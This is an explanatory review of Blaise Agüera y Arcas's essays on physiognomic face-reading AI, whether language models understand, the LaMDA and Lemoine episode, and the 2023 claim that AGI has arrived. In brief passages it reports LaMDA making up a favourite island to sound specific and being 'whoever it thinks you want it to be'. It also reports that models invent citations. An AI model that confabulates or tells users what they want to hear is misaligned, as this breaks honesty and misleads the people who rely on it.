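# Blaise Agüera y Arcas's essays on machine understanding, AGI and AI risk

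## The author and his 2017 essay on reading character from faces

Blaise Agüera y Arcas is an engineer and essayist, and a vice president and fellow at Google. He is chief technology officer of its Technology & Society group and the founder of Paradigms of Intelligence, a team that does basic research on neural computing, evolution and artificial life. He came to Google from Microsoft, where he was a Distinguished Engineer. His Google Research profile, *Blaise Aguera y Arcas*, credits him with inventing federated learning, a way of training a model across many devices without sharing people's private data.

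He has published essays on the blogging platform Medium, in the journal Daedalus and in the magazine Noema, and has co-written research papers in Nature and elsewhere. His book *What Is Intelligence?* came out in 2025. Four of his essays, which Noema's *Blaise Agüera y Arcas* and other records allow us to date, each defend a contested claim about AI:

- May 2017, on Medium: researchers are using machine learning to revive physiognomy, the practice of inferring character from facial appearance, which scientists now regard as pseudoscience.
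- 2021, and later in Daedalus: large language models understand.
- July 2023, in Noema: extinction by rogue AI should not be a global priority.
- October 2023, in Noema: artificial general intelligence has already arrived.

A large language model is a neural network trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, which lets it converse and carry out tasks in language. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that is competent across a very wide range of tasks, though people disagree about where the threshold lies. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe.

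Agüera y Arcas works for Google, which builds large language models and so has reason to like the conclusions of his three later essays. That doesn't make the conclusions wrong, but it is a reason to examine the arguments closely. The 2017 essay fits this pattern less well because it argues against a use of machine vision, a technology Google also develops.

### The thesis and its precedent

Agüera y Arcas wrote "Physiognomy's New Clothes" with the AI researcher Margaret Mitchell and Alexander Todorov, a psychologist who studies first impressions of faces. According to a short University of Notre Dame summary, *Physiognomy's New Clothes*, the three recount the history of physiognomy as a form of scientific racism and accuse some machine learning researchers of continuing it. They examine two papers whose authors said they could predict criminality from faces, and explain why they think the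 models are deeply flawed. In *Physiognomic Artificial Intelligence*, the legal and media scholars Stark and Hutson (2022) date the essay to 6 May 2017. They describe the new software as "the automation of the caliper" and cite the essay among their grounds for calling such methods scientifically baseless.

People like Cesare Lombroso, a nineteenth-century Italian doctor, used the calipers. He examined hundreds of criminals and concluded that they were born criminals. He thought their jaws, foreheads, eyes and ears marked them as throwbacks to an earlier stage of evolution. His theory was discredited in the first half of the twentieth century, partly because he had no valid control group. If you measure convicts without a properly matched set of other people, you can't tell which of their features have anything to do with crime.

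### Wu and Zhang's 90%

The study at the centre of the dispute appeared online in November 2016. Wu and Zhang (2016), in *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions*, which now contains both the study and their later reply to critics, asked whether software could tell criminals from non-criminals using a still photograph of the face. Xiaolin Wu, of McMaster University in Canada, and Xi Zhang, of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, collected 1,856 ID-style photographs of Chinese men aged 18 to 55, none with facial hair or scars. They used a web crawler to gather the photographs of 1,126 non-criminals. The 730 photographs of criminals came from police sources, with 330 published as pictures of wanted suspects and the rest supplied by a city police department under a confidentiality agreement. However, Wu and Zhang count 235 violent and 536 non-violent offenders, which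 adds up to 771 rather than 730.

They cropped each picture to the face and upper neck, shrank it to 80 by 80 pixels, removed the colour and evened out the tones. Then they trained four kinds of classifier (a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort new ones) on nine tenths of the pictures at a time, and tested each on the remaining tenth. The best of the four, a convolutional neural network, classified 89.51% of the men correctly. Labelling every man "non-criminal" would have been right for only 61%, the share of non-criminals in the set, so the network had clearly detected some difference between the two groups of pictures.

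Wu and Zhang identified three measurements that differed between the groups. By the averages in their table, the criminals' upper lips were about 20% more curved, the angle from the tip of the nose to the corners of the mouth was about 23% smaller, and the inner corners of the eyes were about 6% closer together. They took their results to "empirically establish the validity of automated face-induced inference on criminality", and added that a computer, unlike a human judge, has no prejudices.

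Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West, who taught a course on spotting bad quantitative arguments at the University of Washington, offered a more mundane explanation based on where the photographs came from. Their analysis, Calling Bullshit's *Criminal machine learning*, is separate from the 2017 essay and doesn't depend on how the classifiers work. A portrait on a company website is meant to make a good impression, and the man in it, or someone acting for him, probably chose it. Nobody chose the police identity photographs for that purpose, so the two sets of pictures would differ even if the two groups of men were the same.

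The most obvious difference would be a smile. When you smile, the corners of your mouth spread and your upper lip straightens, which changes two of the three measurements in the direction Wu and Zhang reported. Bergstrom and West saw frowns among the criminals and faint smiles among the rest, both in the study's six sample photographs and in its composite faces. They also raised a problem that better photography would not fix, which is that the label "criminal" recorded what the legal system had decided about a man. There is evidence, mostly from the United States, that juries convict unattractive defendants more readily, so a program might learn which faces get people convicted and nothing about who commits crimes.

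I find the point about sources stronger than the one about smiles. Bergstrom and West acknowledge that they had only six of the 1,856 photographs, and a smile does not obviously account for the eye spacing. But any consistent difference between website portraits and police portraits, not just smiling, would be enough for their argument.

Wu and Zhang answered some of these criticisms. Critics had said the sample was too small, and they responded by citing a test from the original study. They had randomly assigned the labels "criminal" and "non-criminal" and retrained the classifiers, whose accuracy fell to 48%. Critics had also noticed white collars on the non-criminals but none on the criminals, and Wu and Zhang replied that the classifiers were given only the cropped faces. They said they had controlled for expressions such as smiling, but not for fainter ones, and that their Chinese students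 and colleagues saw no smiles in the composites, only somewhat more relaxed faces.

The cropping does rule out the collars as a cue. The random-label test shows much less than Wu and Zhang wanted it to. Shuffling the labels gives website portraits and police portraits the same mix of labels, so a classifier that relied entirely on the source of the picture would also have done no better than chance. Bergstrom and West replied that they had never complained of overfitting, the fault this test was meant to exclude. A relaxed expression, like a smile, is also not a fixed trait.

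Wu and Zhang conceded that treating a court's verdict as the truth about a man was "a serious oversight on our part". They also guessed that their accuracy would drop if they controlled for social class, which they couldn't do because they had no data on it.

A later experiment shows how easy it is to get an accuracy like theirs. In *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion*, Bowyer, King and colleagues (2020) trained a simple classifier on 1,721 police mugshots, labelled criminal, and 1,721 pictures from a standard research collection of faces, labelled non-criminal. It scored 95.86% on pictures it had not seen. They then ran it on 689 photographs from a third collection, whose subjects had presumably never been convicted of anything, and it labelled 63% of them criminal. The classifier had learned to tell the first two collections apart, which did not help it classify photographs from a third.

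This doesn't prove that the same thing happened in Wu and Zhang's study, but it puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks it didn't. Bowyer and his colleagues suggest a fairer test, using identical twins of whom one has a criminal record, or pairs of similar-looking people cropped from the same group photograph. They also argue that the whole project is doomed, since a man's face does not change when he plans a crime, commits it or is convicted. I'm less sure that this rules out every weak correlation, because people might treat some faces worse from childhood on. But it does rule out determining from a face whether someone is guilty, which is what a police force would want.

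Even if the 90% accuracy were real, most of the people flagged could be non-offenders. In a group of 10,000 people, 1% of them offenders, a program that was right 90% of the time about offenders and non-offenders alike would flag 90 of the 100 offenders and 990 of the 9,900 others. About 8% of the 1,080 people flagged would be offenders. Wu and Zhang did the same calculation with their own figures, an 89% detection rate, a 7% false alarm rate and a Chinese crime rate of 0.36%, and got 4.39%. They offered it to calm their critics, and said that they strongly opposed any practical use of their method.

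### Wang and Kosinski on sexual orientation

In September 2017, four months after the essay, Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski of Stanford University released a study that set off a similar argument. They had trained a classifier to tell gay people from straight people, using photographs from a dating site where users stated which sex they were looking for. Andrews, Smart and Birhane (2024), in *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions*, give its accuracy as 81% for men and 71% for women, higher than human judges achieved.

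Wang and Kosinski wrote that the gay men's faces were on average more feminine and the lesbians' more masculine, and that this fitted the prenatal hormone theory, which attributes same-sex attraction to unusual exposure to sex hormones in the womb. Critics thought this explanation was premature. The anthropologist Carwil Bjork-James said in Undark's *Facing Facts* that people choose the pictures they post, and that someone posting to a gay dating site will choose the one that looks "most gay". The classifier also associated glasses with gay men, which the hormone theory doesn't explain.

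In Scientific American's *Can We Read a Person's Character from Facial Images?*, Todorov showed how much the choice of picture matters. In an early study he described, people guessed men's sexual orientation from dating-site photographs and were right about 58% of the time, where chance is 50%. With pictures that the men's friends had posted, accuracy fell to 52%. Accuracy in guessing wealth also fell, from 57% with dating photographs to 51.5% with photographs taken under standard conditions. Most of the judges' small advantage over chance came from the way people present themselves, though a neural network may pick up more than human judges do.

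Kosinski said in his defence that he had not set out to test the hormone theory, but to find out whether an algorithm could "out" people and to warn them that a hostile government might try. Yet he and Wang had claimed "strong support" for the theory in the preprint. The critics undermined the claim that sexual orientation shows in the fixed structure of the face, but Kosinski's warning doesn't depend on the biology. Software that picks up on glasses, grooming and choice of photograph could still hurt the people it singles out. Undark reports that Wang and Kosinski's classifier often labelled straight people as gay, so some of the people hurt would be straight.

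### Face-reading research in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have continued this kind of work. Andrews and her colleagues list studies in which researchers claim to detect personality, autism, criminality and lying from people's appearance, including one of a lie detector for job interviews that its makers tested on four participants. Companies sell such tools too. The Israeli firm Faception has advertised its software as able to spot terrorists and paedophiles.

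Some researchers now claim less. *Knowing You at First Glance* (2026) presents a system that infers "apparent personality" from a face, with the warning that its outputs are perceived impressions and no basis for high-stakes decisions. Wu and Zhang came to roughly the same position in their reply, saying they had only wanted to know whether a machine could learn human first impressions. That is a reasonable question, since people do agree with one another about which faces look trustworthy, and Todorov's laboratory has built models that predict those judgements. The mistake is to treat this agreement as evidence about the person being judged.

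Consumer apps are less rigorous. In *When AI Looks Into Your Face, It Spits Out Dangerous Nonsense*, published by the McGill Office for Science and Society, Jonathan Jarry describes giving a face-reading app a photograph of himself with a neutral expression. The app classified him as a bear with a "choleric-melancholic" temperament. When he tried again with a smiling photograph, taken in the same clothes and light, it classified him as a horse with a sanguine temperament.

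The newest evidence comes from *Physiognomy Revisited* (Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh, 2026), which tested two image generators released in 2025, one from Google and one from OpenAI. When shown a face and asked whether the person was gay or straight, both models consistently refused to answer, usually on the grounds that appearance can't settle the matter. But they mostly complied when asked to alter the same face to "look" gay or straight and of a stated race. Depending on the set of faces, Google's model refused at most about 0.1% of these requests, and OpenAI's refused between 17% and 30%.

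Datta and colleagues then trained new classifiers to tell the "gay" pictures from the "straight" ones. These were right 83% to 88% of the time, against roughly 50% when both sets of pictures came from the same request. The original faces were themselves AI-generated, so there was no sexual orientation to detect, and the classifiers could only pick up how the image model depicted gay people. Accuracy similar to the 81% in Wang and Kosinski's study is therefore possible even when the trait does not exist.

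### What European law forbids

The European Union has banned part of this trade under Article 5 of its AI Act, which lists prohibited uses of AI. The bans have been in place since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. Since that August, national authorities have been able to enforce them with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

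Three of the bans bear on faces:

- **Sensitive traits.** Nobody may sell or use a system that sorts individuals by their biometric data in order to infer their race, their sexual orientation or sex life, their politics, their religion or philosophy, or whether they belong to a trade union, as Freshfields, a law firm, summarises the clause. A commercial version of Wang and Kosinski's classifier would seem to fall squarely under it.
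- **Crime prediction.** The Act bans predictions that someone will offend when they rest, in the words of *EU AI Act prohibited practices*, "solely on profiling or personality traits". That probably covers a program that works from the face alone. It is less clear what happens when police combine a face score with other evidence.
- **Emotions.** The text of the law, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*, forbids inferring people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons.

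The list of sensitive traits does not include personality, honesty or intelligence. That ban therefore doesn't cover software that claims to tell from a job applicant's face whether she is an extrovert, although other rules may apply. Stark and Hutson had asked American lawmakers to go much further by rejecting physiognomic AI as a category and treating it as inherently unfair and deceptive.

The bans are also largely untested. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found in early 2026 that no authority had announced any action under Article 5. The European Commission has published guidelines on how to read the article, but they are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say. Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces an amendment, in force since July 2026, that added bans on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images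 and child sexual abuse material, and postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The Act exempts research done before a system reaches the market, so a university group in Europe could repeat Wu and Zhang's experiment without breaching it, though data protection law would still apply to the photographs.

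## Whether language models understand

*Do Large Language Models Understand Us?* (Agüera y Arcas, 2022) challenges the common complaint that machine learning is "just statistics". The 2017 essay had accused researchers of reading too much into what machine learning had found, but by the time he wrote this one, Agüera y Arcas thought people were reading too little into it. He posted a longer draft in December 2021 and published the finished essay in Daedalus the following spring. Most of his evidence comes from his own conversations with LaMDA, a Google chatbot that hardly anyone outside the company could use at the time.

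### The argument

His reply is that statistics "do amount to understanding, in any falsifiable sense", meaning any sense of the word that a test could count against. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. A concept is a pattern of correlation, association and generalisation.
2. A suitable neural network, whether a brain or a piece of software, can learn such patterns from any input, including text.
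3. Understanding can be shallow or deep, and more or less tied to the senses and emotions, but it is unclear how anyone would tell "real" understanding from "fake".
4. Until somebody can, we should drop the idea of fake understanding.

Anyone who thinks that having the concept of a coffee table requires some contact with coffee tables will reject the claim that concepts are only patterns, and the rest of the argument depends on that claim. The conclusion is also more modest than the slogan about statistics, because it is advice about how to talk while we lack a test for understanding and would no longer apply if someone found one.

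In the other half of the essay, Agüera y Arcas says he thinks dialogue requires theory of mind, the ability to model what another being knows, believes and wants, including what it believes about you. His reason is that a good conversational partner has to be consistent. I will notice that you have contradicted yourself only if I have some model of you. So to stay consistent in my eyes, you need a model of me, and of my model of you, and so on without end.

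This inference seems hasty, because a chatbot receives the whole conversation so far as part of its input and could avoid contradicting itself by checking the transcript, without any model of the reader. Theory of mind would help with harder tasks, like guessing what the reader hasn't understood.

Big-brained animals seem to have acquired several abilities together, including complex language, reasoning, long-term planning, theory of mind and consciousness. More speculatively, he suggests that learning complex sequences may make the other abilities possible, and language models are sequence learners. For consciousness he draws on the Princeton psychologist Michael Graziano, who holds that brains evolved machinery for modelling what others are attending to, and that consciousness arises when we apply this machinery to ourselves. He concludes that sequence learning plus social interaction "may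 be" enough for general intelligence and even consciousness, but he offers no experimental evidence on the question.

### What the LaMDA conversations can show

Google trained LaMDA on a huge archive of web pages, and then on a few thousand turns of dialogue that human raters had labelled for whether they were sensible and whether they were specific. When Agüera y Arcas asked for its favourite island, it named Crete. When he asked whether it preferred "Lambda Island", it again chose Crete, describing it as bigger and more interesting and mentioning the palace of Knossos.

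He calls this bullshitting, in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of talking without caring whether what you say is true. The training had encouraged it, since raters marked down "I don't know" as an answer to this very question because it wasn't specific. So the exchange shows that LaMDA had picked up a fact about Crete and could keep a made-up preference consistent for two turns. Agüera y Arcas adds that a made-up inner life, if it stayed consistent, might be impossible to tell from a real one. That is harder to accept, because a novelist can keep a character's tastes consistent for 600 pages without sharing any of them.

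The story of Alice's glasses is a better test. Alice puts her glasses in a drawer and leaves the room, and Bob sneaks in and hides them under a sofa cushion. LaMDA's answer was that Alice would look in the drawer first, and that Bob had moved the glasses. This distinguished what Alice believed from what was true, which is what psychologists look for when they give children "false-belief" tests. But the story has the same plot as those tests, with different names and hiding places, and a model could have learned it from the many descriptions of them.

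Agüera y Arcas told LaMDA that he had dropped a bowling ball on a bottle "and it broke", and LaMDA took "it" to be the bottle. When he said he had dropped a violin on the bowling ball, LaMDA took "it" to be the violin. The bottle comes second in its sentence and the violin comes first, so LaMDA wasn't choosing a noun by its position. It probably hadn't looked up the answer either, since he says that no web page described these mishaps. But the bowling ball survives both times, so a program that merely associated bottles and violins with breaking would also get both right. A more telling test would have the bowling ball break, for example under a steamroller.

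He concedes in an endnote that the exchanges are anecdotal. He says they are not atypical, but also that LaMDA's replies were sometimes off-target or nonsensical, and he doesn't say how often. He used no fixed list of questions and kept no count of failures. The conversations show only that LaMDA did these things at least once, which counts against the claim that such a system never could.

### The grounding objection

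Agüera y Arcas asks how "coffee table" can mean anything to a system that deals only with strings of letters, and answers with the example of Helen Keller, who was blind and deaf and wrote about colour in 1929. Pink made her think of a baby's cheek or a gentle southern breeze. She distinguished the red of warm blood in a healthy body from the red of hell and hate. In a conversation with Agüera y Arcas, LaMDA gave its favourite smells as spring rain and the desert after rain. He says that LaMDA cannot smell but has a rich set of associations that rest, like Keller's colours, on language and, through language, on other people's experience.

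Melanie Mitchell, a complexity researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, drew the opposite conclusion from the same passage. TechTalks' *How can we tell if artificial intelligence understands our language?* quotes her reply on Twitter, where she said of Keller that the passage shows "how embodied her understanding of color is". Keller attached the colour words to smells, textures and temperatures that she had felt. Mitchell has the stronger argument, because Keller used her other senses to make up for the two she lacked, while LaMDA could only associate text with other text.

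Her broader objection is that understanding language requires understanding the world, and that people rely on a great deal of knowledge that nobody writes down. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller had made a stricter version of the argument in 2020. Trott explains in *How could we know if Large Language Models understand language?* that they held that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning, because meaning depends on things outside language, such as what a speaker means to convey. It would be like learning a language from only a dictionary, which explains words using other words. The philosopher John Searle made a related point with his "Chinese Room", in which a system follows instructions to produce the right Chinese characters without understanding the characters.

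Agüera y Arcas returned to the subject in his 2025 book *What Is Intelligence?* Its chapter *Generality*, published by Antikythera, describes a 2023 experiment in which researchers asked a language model to judge how similar pairs of sensory stimuli were from written descriptions alone. The stimuli covered pitch, loudness, colour, consonants, taste and the timbre of instruments. The model's ratings generally correlated well with people's, and bigger models did better. The experiment shows that a good deal of what Mitchell thought was missing from text, such as which tastes are close to one another, can be recovered from it, though it doesn't show that the model tastes anything.

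The strict version of the grounding objection also applies to fewer systems than it did. Trott notes that Bender and Koller allowed for partial understanding in models trained on more than text, and many models now learn from images and sound too. Agüera y Arcas argues in the book that vision is no more "real" a sense than text, since the rest of the brain sees only a heavily processed version of what reaches the eyes. But he told MIT's Poggio Lab in 2026 that a model would grasp three-dimensional space better if it also learned from video, and that being able to experiment, as a crawling baby does, is a big advantage. On his view, the remaining objection is about how efficiently and how well a model learns.

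### Judging by behaviour and judging by mechanism

In 2022, Sean Trott, a researcher then working at the University of California, San Diego, divided participants in the debate into two camps. One camp, which he calls "axiomatic rejection", rules out understanding in advance on the grounds that language models lack something it requires. The other applies a "duck test", by which a model understands if it behaves as though it does.

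He sees problems with both positions. If you have ruled out understanding in advance, any test that a language model passes must be a bad test, including tests we use on people. If you rely on the duck test, you have to say how many tests are enough, and you can be fooled. Trott's example is BERT, an earlier Google language model that did well on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. It was relying on telltale words that the test's makers had accidentally left in the questions. Once researchers removed these cues, it scored no better than chance.

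Trott ends up closer to the duck test, but with many different tests instead of one. He also allows evidence about what goes on inside a model. Some psychologists think readers build a "situation model", a mental picture of who is where and what has happened, and Trott points out that researchers could investigate whether a language model has acquired one. This matters for Agüera y Arcas's argument that we should stop distinguishing real understanding from fake because we have no way to tell them apart. Two programs might have given identical answers to every question so far, one by looking them up and the other by working them out. The difference between them is real, and you could find it by asking new questions or examining the programs.

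Agüera y Arcas has since said something quite similar. In *Is There Anything "Artificial" About Artificial Intelligence?*, an interview for the Los Angeles Review of Books, Crockett (2025) asked him whether language models are limited because they are just statistical. He answered that you can memorise the multiplication table for one-digit numbers, but not for three-digit numbers, which would have 810,000 entries. To compress that table you have to find a method, and he thinks that this kind of compression "forces understanding". He told the Poggio Lab that the question to ask about a model's picture of the world is how well it generalises, on a scale from a lookup table to a full simulation.

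This argument is stronger than the one in the Daedalus essay, but it brings back the distinction between real and fake understanding. A lookup table that happened to pass would be fake understanding, or at least very poor understanding. The multiplication example also leaves out an intermediate case, such as BERT's use of telltale words, a compact method that worked on the test but had little to do with the skill the test was meant to measure.

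The most detailed debate among researchers on this question is about theory of mind. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025), a review, describes a study in which Michal Kosinski, the psychologist who built the sexual-orientation classifier, gave 11 language models two kinds of false-belief task. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-old children do.

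Agüera y Arcas helped to write a harder test, described in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (Street, Siy and colleagues, 2024). The team wrote new questions by hand and gave them to five models and a group of adults. The questions were about nested mental states. What Alice thinks Bob believes is second-order, and the hardest questions were sixth-order. GPT-4 matched the adults overall and beat them at sixth order, and Google's Flan-PaLM came close. Most of the team worked at Google, but Google's model didn't score highest, which makes company loyalty a less likely explanation for the result. The team concluded that the best models had developed "a generalised capacity" for theory of mind.

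New questions make it unlikely that the models had memorised the answers, but they don't rule out a shortcut that works on ordinary stories of this type. The psychologist Tomer Ullman looked for one in 2023 by making small changes to the standard tasks, such as putting the hidden object in a transparent container. The models he tested often gave the answer that fitted the original story. It would have been useful to test LaMDA on a version in which Alice's drawer was made of glass, so that she could see it was empty.

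*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes research from 2025 that analyzed the models' errors on Ullman's altered tasks. Many of the errors went away when researchers spelled out what the changed situation implied. This suggests that the models often failed to work out what a person in the story could see, but were better at inferring what the person would believe once they had that information. That is a failure of understanding, but a narrower one than having no theory of mind.

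Agüera y Arcas complains that critics hold machines to a standard they would never apply to people. He says that when Mitchell told the audience at a public debate in Seattle that language models lack common sense, he gave her three or four common-sense questions, and she got one wrong. He is right that one mistake shows very little and that critics still cite errors newer models seldom make. But neither point invalidates Ullman's method. If a model repeatedly fails after a change that barely troubles people, we can learn something about how it was getting its answers.

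### Blake Lemoine

In June 2022 Google put the engineer Blake Lemoine on leave after he published transcripts of his conversations with LaMDA, which he said was conscious, sentient and a person. The company later fired him. Agüera y Arcas had helped evaluate Lemoine's claims inside Google, and he responded to them in Noema with the philosopher of technology Benjamin Bratton.

In *The Model Is The Message*, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas reject Lemoine's inference as "motivated anthropomorphic projection". They say that LaMDA improvises, that its personality comes mostly from the prompt and the conversation, and that it is "no one but whomever it thinks you want it to be". But they add that an AI might be intelligent without being sentient. People projected a mind onto ELIZA, a chatbot from 1966, even though its replies were scripted. LaMDA, by contrast, composed new sentences to suit Lemoine,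 and they argue that to do so it must have been modelling what he thought of it. They call this "mind modeling" and consider it basic to social intelligence.

The explanation fits the transcripts, but so does a simpler one. A model that has learned how conversations go will follow leading questions with agreeable answers, and it may not need a separate model of the person asking. Transcripts alone aren't enough to choose between the two explanations. The point about projection also applies to the Daedalus essay. Agüera y Arcas had opened one of his first conversations with LaMDA by asking whether it was a philosophical zombie, an imagined being that behaves exactly like a person but has no inner experience. LaMDA replied that it wasn't, and that he couldn't prove he wasn't one either. If LaMDA became whoever the user wanted, it would have become good at arguing back with someone who began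 like that.

### From prediction to reasoning

In the Daedalus essay, Agüera y Arcas predicted that longer arguments and stories would need "critique, inner dialogue, deliberation, and iteration", and this forecast has held up well. He wrote that LaMDA said the first thing that came to mind, but he saw a small beginning of this process in the way it drafted about twenty replies and then used the same model to rank and filter them.

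In 2022 a team at Google showed how much a language model's answers can improve when it writes out intermediate steps. Antikythera's *Transformers*, another chapter of the book, repeats their example of a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27. When the prompt included a worked solution to a similar problem, the model wrote out its own steps and got 9. Developers have since trained "reasoning models" to write long chains of such steps before answering.

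He also co-wrote a study of those chains, *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026), which compared reasoning models with ordinary chatbots on 8,262 problems. The reasoning models' chains were much more likely to include self-questioning, changes of perspective and reconciliation of conflicting views, even when the chains were of similar length. The team then found a feature inside a small reasoning model that was active on words like "Oh!" in conversation. When they amplified it while the model played a game of combining numbers to reach a target, accuracy rose from 27.1% to 54.8%, and it fell to 23.8% when they pushed the feature the other way.

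The researchers changed something inside the model and saw its reasoning improve, which is evidence about mechanism that the Daedalus essay didn't have. It is less certain that they found an inner society. The intervention also made the model check its work far more often, and the model may simply produce an "Oh!" before checking again. They tested the intervention on one small model and one arithmetic game. But they also found that models they rewarded only for correct, properly formatted answers began to question themselves without any training in dialogue, which is close to what Agüera y Arcas had predicted.

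In *What Is Intelligence?*, Agüera y Arcas rests his case mainly on prediction, which he proposes is the same thing as intelligence. In the *Transformers* chapter he argues that predicting the next word reliably would require understanding almost everything. For example, if someone drops a bowling ball on a violin, goes to the repair shop and pulls out "my poor mangled" something, filling the gap requires knowing which of the two objects breaks. The argument is convincing for a perfect predictor, but actual models are imperfect, and it doesn't establish which parts of the world they can fail to understand and still predict as well as they do.

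Agüera y Arcas told Crockett that the success of language models was "a very powerful vindication" of the hypothesis that brains evolved to predict the future. Reasoning models fit this account less well. Developers first train a model to predict text, then turn it into a reasoning model by rewarding it for correct answers, including those it reaches by reasoning found nowhere in its training data. He can still call this prediction, since he has always included an agent's own actions among the things it predicts. He told the Poggio Lab that the point of a brain is to make predictions across different possible futures and pick the better one. But picking requires a standard for what counts as better, which a model can't get from prediction alone.

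## The claim that AGI is already here

Agüera y Arcas went further in October 2023, eighteen months after the Daedalus essay. In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, he and Peter Norvig, a former director of research at Google and co-author of a standard AI textbook, argued that the leading language models of that year had achieved the most important parts of AGI. They meant the models behind ChatGPT, Bard, LLaMA and Claude, which they called frontier models because they were the most capable general-purpose models of the time.

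### ENIAC and five kinds of generality

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig compare the AI models of 2023 with ENIAC, a computer completed in 1945. ENIAC was far slower, less reliable and harder to use than later computers. But engineers could program it with sequences, loops and conditional steps, so it could do many kinds of calculation that earlier machines, such as the Differential Analyzer, could not. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig think people will look back on the models of 2023 in the same way, as crude machines that were already general-purpose.

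The comparison makes the claim sound more exact than it is. Generality has a precise meaning for computers because Alan Turing described in 1936 a machine that could carry out any computation, given the right instructions and enough time and memory. There is no agreed definition of general intelligence that is similarly precise. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, commenting on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, suspects that much talk about general intelligence illegitimately mixes Turing's idea with whatever humans have.

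Without a definition of that kind, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig list five ways in which the models are general:

- Topics: the models learn from text on anything people have written about online.
- Tasks: the same model can summarise, translate, answer questions, tell stories and call on other software.
- Modalities: many models handle images as well as text, and some handle sound, video or a robot's sensors.
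- Languages: they converse in dozens of languages and can translate between pairs for which they saw no example translations.
- Instructability: they can pick up a new task from the prompt alone, without further training, which researchers call in-context learning.

The claim depends mostly on in-context learning. A model could cover many topics and languages just because its training data did, and Agüera y Arcas and Norvig say that a system trained on many tasks is still narrow if engineers chose all the tasks in advance. With in-context learning, a user can describe a task that the engineers never thought of. In one of their examples, the user tells a model that "equiantonyms" are opposites with the same number of letters, then asks for some. If this works in general, the model's range extends beyond the tasks in its training data to any task someone can put into words.

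Agüera y Arcas and Norvig conclude that frontier models perform competently at "pretty much any information task that can be done by humans", as long as people can pose and answer it in ordinary language and measure the result. But they begin the essay by admitting that the models invent scholarly citations and court cases, repeat biases from their training data and make simple arithmetic mistakes. Arithmetic is an information task that meets these conditions, so their conclusion is too strong by their own account. They also say that fixing every flaw would require superintelligence, meaning AI that is better than humans at almost any cognitive task. That may be true of all the flaws together, but the arithmetic mistakes can be fixed with a calculator.

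### Four diagnoses and a distinction

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig give four reasons why people resist the claim. One is doubt about metrics, which they partly share. A person who passes a law exam can usually do much of a lawyer's other work, but developers often tune models to the kind of questions on the exam, so a model that passes may lack those other skills. They also warn that people mistake fluency for intelligence.

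Another reason is commitment to a rival theory. For decades many researchers thought intelligence consisted of manipulating symbols by the rules of logic. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig think this approach failed because words like "chair" and "red" have vague boundaries and very few inferences hold without exception. They count the linguist Noam Chomsky and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus among the holdouts, and answer that a neural network can in theory learn to approximate anything a computer can compute. This answer is weaker than it sounds, because it leaves open whether training on a realistic amount of text will produce the network we want.

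The other two reasons are the wish to keep humans special and worry about jobs and inequality. Here Agüera y Arcas and Norvig ask people to separate whether AGI exists from whether it should. That's sensible, but explaining why someone might reject a claim doesn't support it. Emily Bender, the linguist behind the strict grounding objection, pointed out that the four reasons don't include the claim being false.

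The most useful part of the essay is its distinction between prescriptive and empirical objections. A prescriptive objection is that an AGI has to be built in a certain way, whatever tests it passes. An empirical objection is that a system built in the current way won't pass the tests. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig reject prescriptive objections because they think passing a good test should be enough, and a bad test should be improved. They welcome empirical objections, but think passing the test refutes them.

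The philosopher Tim Maudlin has an objection that doesn't fit either category. In the Daily Nous discussion he returns to the lookup table, which could answer any typed question without being intelligent if it were big enough. He adds that a system's origin and workings are evidence, as well as its behaviour. You can usually recognise fruit in a grocery shop at a glance, but you have reason to look harder if you know that people have been making convincing fakes. Someone can argue this way without demanding a particular design, because the claim is that good answers from a human and from a machine may support different predictions about the next question.

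Agüera y Arcas and Norvig leave consciousness out of their definition because nobody knows how to detect it. Asking a model doesn't help, because its answer depends on how developers have trained and prompted it. Developers had trained ChatGPT and Bard, for example, to deny being conscious. Knowing whether a system is conscious also wouldn't change how well it does at any task. Their argument is convincing if AGI is a matter of competence, which is how some of their critics also define it.

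### The replies

In *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (Marcus, 2023), Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis accused them of "an epic act of goal-post shifting". Marcus had earlier defined AGI as flexible, general intelligence at least about as resourceful and reliable as a human's. He had consulted Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg, who helped to coin the term. The models of 2023 fell well short of that standard. Marcus and Davis said the models couldn't count, follow the rules of chess reliably or write a biography without making things up, and that Marcus's nine-year-old was better at multiplying five-digit numbers.

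Their best argument is against the phrase "the most important parts", which they also attacked. Nobody has built a finished AGI by Marcus's standard, so nobody knows which parts are the most important, and planning or a lasting model of the world might matter more than anything the models had. They are less convincing when they say that the World Wide Web also has many uses its inventors never planned, and that this doesn't make it AGI. People had to build the online shops, whereas a language model asked to translate a letter does the translating itself.

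Most of the failures Marcus has pointed to were temporary. According to *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*, a post on the forum LessWrong, he published problems in 2020 that the language model GPT-2 couldn't solve, and two years later its successor GPT-3 could solve most of them. He then listed 15 that GPT-3 couldn't solve, and within about a year GPT-4 could solve most of those. So a failure today is weak evidence that a different approach is needed. But later progress doesn't support the 2023 essay's claim, which was about what models could do at the time.

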